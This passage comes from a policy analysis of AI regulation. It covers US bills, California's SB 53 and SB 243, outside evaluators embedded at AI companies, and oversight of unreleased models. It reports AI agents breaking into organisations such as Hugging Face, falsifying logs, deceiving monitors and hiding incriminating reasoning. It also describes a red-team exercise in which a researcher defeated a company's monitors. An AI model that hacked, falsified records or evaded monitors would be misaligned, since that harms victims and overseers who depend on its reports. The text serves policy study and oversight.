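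Its definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than California's. Theft of the weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was injured. The company would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. Under these rules, developers would have found it much harder to argue that they did not need to report the break-ins of 2026.

The largest addition is a power to stop a company from using its own model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The company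 can request a hearing, where the government must justify the order, and can later challenge a final order in court.

If the secretary had issued a provisional order on 13 July in the example, it would have expired by 27 August. A final order issued on 27 August could have kept the model switched off until 25 November. The company would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for disobeying, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs or weights, so the company could not get around it by distilling a copy.

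It is unclear whether the secretary could have used this power in July. The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. Falsified logs are a bad sign, but they may not show that harm on that scale is close. The secretary would also have to learn of the danger in time, most likely from the company.

In exchange for these powers, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. The section on state laws has no transition period, but developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework and register, so state duties could end well before the federal ones replaced them.

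Trahan may drop this exchange. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she is rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws. The new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The disclosure and audit requirements directly address a use of unreleased models that the current text covers only in general terms. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

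The American AI Security Act would let the government examine models earlier, but only those a company intends to release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, MeriTalk reports. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a covered model before its first release and after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed the deadline.

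President Trump's executive order of 2 June is weaker still. It tells agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states explicitly that this does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A stronger Senate draft was under discussion in September, but the negotiators had not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block releases.

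The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would intervene earliest. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Current models have already shown some ability to do the first two, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how regulators applied the full list. The pause would make questions about internal use less urgent, because companies would have fewer new models to use.

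None of these bills is likely to become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass. The two state laws are therefore the best guide to which American duties would apply to the hypothetical model in February.

### The burden on research and the risk to trade secrets

Developers reasonably object to rules on internal use. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a training program is testing the model and getting work done at the same time. A law that treats every such session as regulated use would add paperwork to ordinary experiments, including safety experiments. Kwon and Casper acknowledge this danger, but say that a loose definition of research would let companies exempt almost anything.

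The burden depends on what the law requires. Four summaries a year are a small burden for a company that spends billions on training. Advance approval would be a much larger one. If a company produced a new internal version every week and each had to wait 30 days for a government review, about four versions would be waiting at any time, and staff would always be working with a model at least a month old. None of the three laws in the example requires advance approval. The FRONTIER Act would not either, since its emergency orders apply only after the government has found a specific danger.

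The objection about trade secrets is stronger. A useful report on an internal model might reveal what it can do, how the company tests it and which research it speeds up. Competitors and foreign governments would like to know all of this. The information could leak through a hack or a public-records request, and a regulator holding such reports from every leading developer would be an attractive target.

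Confidentiality is the usual way to protect trade secrets in these reports. The FRONTIER Act would restrict each full report to officials who need it for their work, and would let companies remove trade secrets from published versions. The state laws protect secrets partly by requiring only summaries. But regulators may be unable to check a summary that is vague enough to be of no use to competitors.

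Regulators could instead see more detail under tighter security. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle confidential information. AI regulators would still need secure facilities and staff who understand the tests, and the companies they would be checking want to hire the same people.

These burdens are a better argument against requiring approval for each internal version than against requiring incident reports. A company whose model has just deceived its monitors has to investigate anyway, so reporting the incident within 72 hours adds little work.

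Strict rules in one place can also lead a company to use its model elsewhere rather than more safely. The developer in the example could avoid much of the uncertainty about EU law by keeping the model and its results away from the Paris office, while the San Francisco office kept using the model as before.

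## How outsiders can check models they cannot use

Most of the duties in these laws begin with a company's written account of itself. Outsiders can compare that account with what a model does if the model is on sale, but otherwise they depend on the company, its employees and the few people it gives access.

### What is lost when a model has no users

Users find faults that nobody thought to test for. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery by talking to it. Academics run their own experiments on public models, journalists publish strange answers, and customers complain.

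*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from a group of academics, recommends making more use of this outside scrutiny. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, it proposes a government system where users can report incidents and a "safe harbor" for independent researchers, whom companies can discourage by threatening to close their accounts. Neither proposal helps with an unreleased model, because it has no users to report incidents and researchers don't have accounts that need protecting.

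A model's victims sometimes notice the harm themselves, as Hugging Face did, but most of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 learned of the break-ins from the developers. If a model deceives only its own developer, there is no outside victim to report it.

### Reports that companies write about themselves

California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice all expect developers to report on risks from internal use, but none sets out in detail what a good report contains. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single standard for all three. Whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this use is safe.

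The report would cover two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses it. For each, the company would examine means, motive and opportunity. In the attack on Hugging Face, the means were the agents' hacking skills, the nearest thing to a motive was their training to succeed at tasks, and the opportunity came from gaps in their isolation. For an insider, the means might be a helpful-only model, the motive might be money or ideology, and the opportunity might be an account that nobody monitors.

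Harm requires all three, so a company can argue that a model is safe by showing that one is missing. But a model that is good enough at hacking may be able to create its own opportunity by switching off a monitor, which weakens that argument.

Regulators would see more than the public under this standard. Maheshwari and colleagues intend companies to submit the information about insiders mainly in confidence, presumably because a published list of weak controls would help a disloyal employee. The company would choose the evidence for both the public and the confidential versions.

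In an outside review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

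For a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. An ordinary reader, who has none of this access, might notice a weak argument but can't tell whether the company's summary overstates or understates the evidence.

The timing of outside tests also matters, because they can't prevent harm from internal use if staff already have the model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked about this in a survey covering OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One company said outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal use began. Another said it had completed them before then, and a third said the same of its tests for cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness (a model's ability to recognize facts about its situation, such as that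 it is being tested).

The companies' rules for internal use differed just as much. One had no formal risk requirements, while another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI cited its rule on extra safeguards for Critical models, though it had no such model when it answered. The companies reported all of this themselves and may have changed their practices since.

### Employees who report a problem

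Employees can see things that a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and requires an internal channel for these disclosures. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), an employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company. For other violations of the act, only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

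The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem by chance may not be covered. It applies when those employees tell the Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can deal with the problem. It does not cover telling journalists or outside evaluators, although other employment laws may protect some of those conversations.

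In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Employees who believe his account will be less likely to talk, whoever is right about the dismissals.

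Giving fewer people access to an internal model, as Stix and colleagues recommend, improves security by limiting who can misuse or copy it. It can also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers, since fewer people are in a position to notice that something is wrong.

Congress may pass whistleblower protection for AI staff. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that such protection could win the large majorities needed to override a presidential veto, but he is less sure of this than of support for better security.

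### What METR could see at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best example so far of outsiders examining unreleased models at several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

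METR examined the companies over a fixed month rather than at a product launch, so it could include models that had no release date. It hopes to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the report, but they approved which non-public facts about them appeared in it. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn before approving those facts, without METR telling anyone. This is a serious weakness, because a company with alarming results could have left without readers knowing it had taken part.

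METR is unusually open about the pressure to stay on good terms with the companies, because its work depends on them. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These compromises probably didn't determine the main conclusion, since it is itself unflattering. But the public report wasn't designed to show which of the four companies had the weakest controls, which a regulator would want to know.

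Outsiders working on site can find things that a questionnaire would miss. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a separate exercise in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. That result is less reassuring given OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6 Astra puts less incriminating information in its reasoning.

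### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have now given evaluators access, but Anthropic has come much closer to keeping the promise.

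Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a team from the outside evaluator METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

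Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Evaluators with a middle level of access get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations, each with its own task.

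| Evaluator and company | People and time | What they examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | First phase covers one run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Only approved employees may speak freely |
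| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right will matter because Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Citing the pilot's terms, Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that Apollo can report it if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

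Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's power to choose which employees Apollo may interview and to withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo's announcement supports this part of the criticism.

Evaluators also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with bad news might well keep quiet as a result. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements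 over time.

A larger omission, according to Zvi, is that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, which was the first task in Amodei's description.

OpenAI also describes the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump presented this voluntary agreement to the leading AI companies at the end of September. It encourages them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but important questions about funding, access and reporting remain open. Altman promised more than the accord calls for, so OpenAI may well be meeting the accord's terms while falling short of his promise.

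### What deeper access revealed about Anthropic

A METR report published on 5 November gives some idea of what the new evaluators might find, although METR began that work before the embedded programme and kept it separate. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees over about 11 weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI itself. The estimate is highly uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

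METR's estimate is more worrying than Anthropic's earlier account, which found no sustained doubling. It is also hard for outsiders to reach on their own. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

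The public still can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk, along with an analysis of what might slow progress down. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too. That is a serious reason, but without the redacted details, readers have to trust METR about whether the acceleration will continue.

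### Audits required by law

Companies can narrow or end voluntary arrangements, so several states are turning to audits. California came close to requiring third-party audits in 2024. SB 1047 included them, but SB 53 left them out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Senator Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the state's next governor.

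California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that support independent audits of AI models. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The bills create a supply of recognised auditors, but the state would need further rules to make every frontier developer use one at each stage.

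On 18 November Newsom published recommendations for such rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the rules would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The state would also set baseline standards for all companies. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own safety framework cannot tell whether that framework is good enough.

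Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. If OpenAI keeps retiring models about six months after they first appear, it will have replaced its current lineup about twice before the audits begin.

Audits can also rest on very different amounts of evidence. AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the proposal, in which AVERI argues that a credible audit depends on deep access. Without such labels, a company could call both a week of reading documents and a year of unrestricted access an "audit".

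Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, reports doubts that anyone can oversee AI at a reasonable cost and warns that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. This warning applies more to a law that prescribes particular tests than to one that approves testing organisations, because the organisations can change their tests as models change.

### Whether the evaluators are independent, and whether there are enough of them

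A company that chooses its own evaluator is likely to prefer a friendly one. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor.

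METR's ties evidently haven't stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings. It found one of Anthropic's safety arguments inadequate and then, weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, reported that the company's research was accelerating. Outsiders, though, can't know what METR decided not to write. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic could send its evaluators home, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

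Evaluators' financial ties to developers raise a similar problem. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies supply the access and computing credits it needs. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an evaluator. Paying evaluators from a public fund, or from a common pool funded by a fee on every large developer, would make their next contract depend less on a favourable report.

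Also, very few people can do this work. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, with six days on site. One of them wrote afterwards that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

More people would help only up to a point. Six evaluators who each read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need almost nine years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's scan for incidents picked out. Outsiders will therefore have to rely on AI tools for some of their checks, possibly including models made by the company they are checking. They can reduce the risk of relying on these tools by reading a random sample themselves and comparing their judgements with the tools'.

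### Secrecy and security clearance

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from evaluators who also work for their rivals. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly for this reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also keeps the embedded team's work from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects. This protects trade secrets, but it prevents the team from asking some of the colleagues best able to help.

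Evaluators may most need the facts that a company most wants to hide. Before the October agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters. If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, it can use the label to hide an embarrassing result. It would be better to fix the categories of trade secrets in advance, as Anthropic has done with METR, and let a neutral third party settle disputes.

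Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that knows them could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity test that used secure computation, which can let two parties get a result without showing each other their data. The computation took just over a minute, so speed need not be an obstacle. But this kind of test measures what a model can do, so it wouldn't reveal that the developer had ignored a warning.

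Security clearance matters when tests involve weapons, because governments classify some of what an evaluator needs to know to judge whether a model's advice would work. Cleared officials can use that information, but they may be unable to publish the reasons for their conclusions, and a private evaluator without clearance may be unable to check them. Requiring clearance for everyone would worsen the shortage of evaluators and exclude many foreign researchers. A clearance requirement makes more sense for particular tests than for a review of whether a company investigates its incidents.

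### Whether governments can verify the companies' claims

The Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026 describes California's approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think this can give lawmakers better evidence before they decide on stricter rules.

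California's approach so far relies more on trust than on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie group defends the approach but agrees that California needs a stronger system of evaluators and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state can check whether a company has published a framework and filed its summaries, but generally not whether a summary is accurate about a model that no state official has seen.

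California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can investigate once there is a reason to. In November the state sued OpenAI, and Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the state can prove that number, it learned far more than OpenAI's public reports contain. But Hugging Face had made the attack public four months earlier, and a failure that stayed inside OpenAI might never have prompted an investigation.

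Government experts can find flaws in AI models when companies give them access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. Its experts later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released product. An attacker who combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could take control in about half of attempts. But OpenAI had invited the testers, and a company that wanted to hide a flaw could have declined to invite them.

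The competition for expert staff is already visible among the Carnegie report's contributors. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives the companies' confidential summaries, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

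## Whether to regulate uses instead, and who should have access to the strongest models

Frontier laws have little to do with what a chatbot tells a lonely teenager, but regulators also oversee the AI that most people use. California and China have separate rules for chatbots, and the US Federal Trade Commission has investigated them. Some critics of frontier laws think most AI regulation should take this form, with rules for how people use AI instead of rules for the companies that train it.

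### Rules for companion chatbots

Governor Newsom signed SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. It applies to AI systems that respond like a person and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that only do customer service, technical assistance or internal research. The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to people in California, even if another company trained the model.

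An operator must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law doesn't require operators to check ages, so an operator that never asks may avoid the duties towards minors.

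Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A thousand users each injured by one violation could together claim at least $1 million, the most that California can fine a frontier developer for one violation of SB 53.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Operators of companion chatbots, of any size | Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP |
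| Main concern | Self-harm, sexual content for minors, and users who mistake a machine for a person | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Models without outside users | Generally not covered | Covered |
| Who can sue | Injured people | The Attorney General, for most violations |

A start-up that rents GPT-6.2 Sol to run a companion app has duties under SB 243 but not SB 53. OpenAI could have duties under both, if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. Neither law can replace the other, because the suicide protocol that SB 243 requires would not have protected Hugging Face, and one user's death is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

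The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* treats SB 243 as part of a wave of chatbot bills. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, has already proposed changes to it in another bill, SB 300. Industry groups including TechNet opposed SB 300, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, opened its inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The commission used its power to demand information for a study, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

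China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed concerns similar to those behind California's rules. Under the draft, providers had to remind users that they were talking to a machine and have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide.

### The case for regulating uses

One argument for focusing on uses is that this is where most people encounter AI and where it already harms them. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that discussing what AI might one day decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. It also suggests that predictions of disaster may help AI companies raise money. The Indian Express' *AI's dangers are real. But are we asking the right questions?* likewise raises the concern that apocalyptic scenarios distract from present abuses.

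Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known academic version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They say that by far the most speculative risk they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing the wrong goal. If they are right about AI's future, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than misalignment.

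Lawmakers' attention is limited, but California passed a chatbot law and a frontier-model law within two weeks. The harm from AI development is no longer hypothetical. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the summer's break-ins happened during research and testing, so rules for customers would not have covered them. The damage so far has been small, however, so the incidents are a good reason to regulate development, but not to put it ahead of protecting children from chatbots.

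Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that a model's danger depends on where and how it is used. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, so they think it couldn't manage the risks of each one. Even within insurance, a company might let AI decide claims or only have it turn scanned forms into text. Many defences also work best when they are applied outside the model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whether or not the attacker used a chatbot.

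This argument is convincing for a model that thousands of other businesses use, but it is much weaker when the developer is the user. OpenAI chose the task, tools and reasoning budgets for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it was responsible for isolating them. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, says safeguards must cover public releases and also "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". Toh thus treats work inside the company as a use, and a law that regulates uses is inconsistent if it leaves out the developer's own.

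The third argument is about competition. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai and an advocate of open-source AI, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that regulating applications targets real harms and can hold the people most responsible directly liable. He also thinks that open development makes AI safer, because more people with different expertise can find and counter threats. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones and share their flaws. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

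Whether rules for developers entrench large firms depends on what the rules require. A licence that takes years to get would keep newcomers out. SB 53 mostly requires the biggest developers to publish and report information, which is unlikely to protect them from competition. Rules for uses can be harder on small firms. SB 243 applies even to a two-person company that rents its model, can't retrain it, and may have no lawyer.

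Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it

- responds to anticipated harm instead of demonstrated harm;
- restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of making law.

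They apply these tests to limits on what companies may release. A release ban meant to stop criminals restricts the developer, and so its law-abiding customers, because of what someone else might do. But the same tests support rules on internal use, because the harm has already happened, the developer was directly responsible for it, and a legislature can pass the rules in the ordinary way.

In September the two published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a response to the summer's incidents, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. They argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that lawmakers should make this clear. They also want standards for how AI companies organise and govern themselves.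 So the best-known critics of treating AI as an exceptional danger now support some rules aimed at developers.

### Where the two approaches agree

Even in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor supported transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection, and legal protection for outside researchers. They expected these measures to help whether or not AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. SB 53 already contains versions of the first three. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that Congress had still not acted on the measures both camps want, including audits.

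Other dangerous technologies have rules at several stages. Lawfare gives the example of aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies, and further rules cover who may fly it, how airlines maintain it and where it may land. Licensing pilots does not remove the need to regulate manufacturers. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) similarly discusses regulating AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications.

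The main conflict, which no compromise in the wording of a law will settle, is over who may have a powerful model. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for limiting how many people or states have a dangerous capability. Their examples include licences to build powerful AI and bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage and recover wherever an attack comes from. Someone who expects AI to escape human control would reject open-weight releases because nobody can take them back.

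### The incentive to keep a model inside

If legal duties begin only when a company releases a model, the company can avoid them by keeping the model for itself. For example, a company might be able to make $300 million by selling a model, or gain a head start in research worth $250 million by being the only one to use it. It would then choose to sell, but if release brought tests and delays that cost $80 million, selling would be worth $220 million and the company would do better to keep the model private. If it had to bear the same cost before using the model internally, private use would be worth $170 million, and selling would again be the better choice.

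The size of this effect depends on the duty. Publishing a transparency report under SB 53 costs too little to change many decisions. The government review in the American AI Security Act could delay a release by up to 60 days. If a model would otherwise be on sale for 180 days before being replaced, that delay would take away a third of its time on the market, though the company could start the review while still running its own tests. So far, failed safety tests are better documented than legal duties as a reason for withholding models, so this is mainly a warning about how to write future laws.

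Unclear requirements can restrict access to models as much as a strict rule would. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Claude Fable 5 soon after its release, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI strategy and now works at OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a compulsory licence, and that nobody knew its requirements, including the officials in charge. He predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until a safety standard existed.

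That was too gloomy, at least for Fable. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic adjusted the model's safeguards, according to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. But the editorial says that if regulators held models back for longer, several generations of improvements could build up out of public reach. The few people with access could gain great power, and the eventual release could come as a sudden shock instead of in steps that give society time to adapt.

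Starting some duties at training or internal use would largely remove this incentive. MacCarthy and Beier go further and want policymakers to oversee the creation of science-based protocols for AI research itself. Liability of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor propose would also cover unreleased models, because a company would pay for the damage its agents did. But victims can't sue over a break-in they never noticed, so the law would also need to require companies to report incidents.

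### Four positions on access

GPT-6 Astra went from internal use to selected customers and then to general sale within a few weeks. The dispute over access is therefore partly about how long each stage should last and who decides when it ends. Some people, though, want certain models to stay at one stage permanently, or not to be built at all.

| Position | Who gains power | Who bears the risk | Oversight it needs |
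|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest models inside companies | Developers and their executives | Outsiders, who get few of the benefits | Regular inspection of internal use |
| Give selected defenders and researchers access first | Approved organisations and whoever approves them | Organisations left off the list | Published criteria, time limits and security checks on recipients |
| Release widely with safeguards | Ordinary users and businesses, but also some attackers | Poorly defended organisations | Independent tests of safeguards, and monitoring for misuse |
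| Stop training stronger models | Owners of existing models, and anyone who secretly continues | People who would have benefited from better models | Monitoring of large data centres, probably in several countries |

#### Keep them inside

The people in Mills's article who favour permanent internal use are anonymous, so nobody can ask them how it would work. The closest named example is OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that was a decision about one model, not a general policy.

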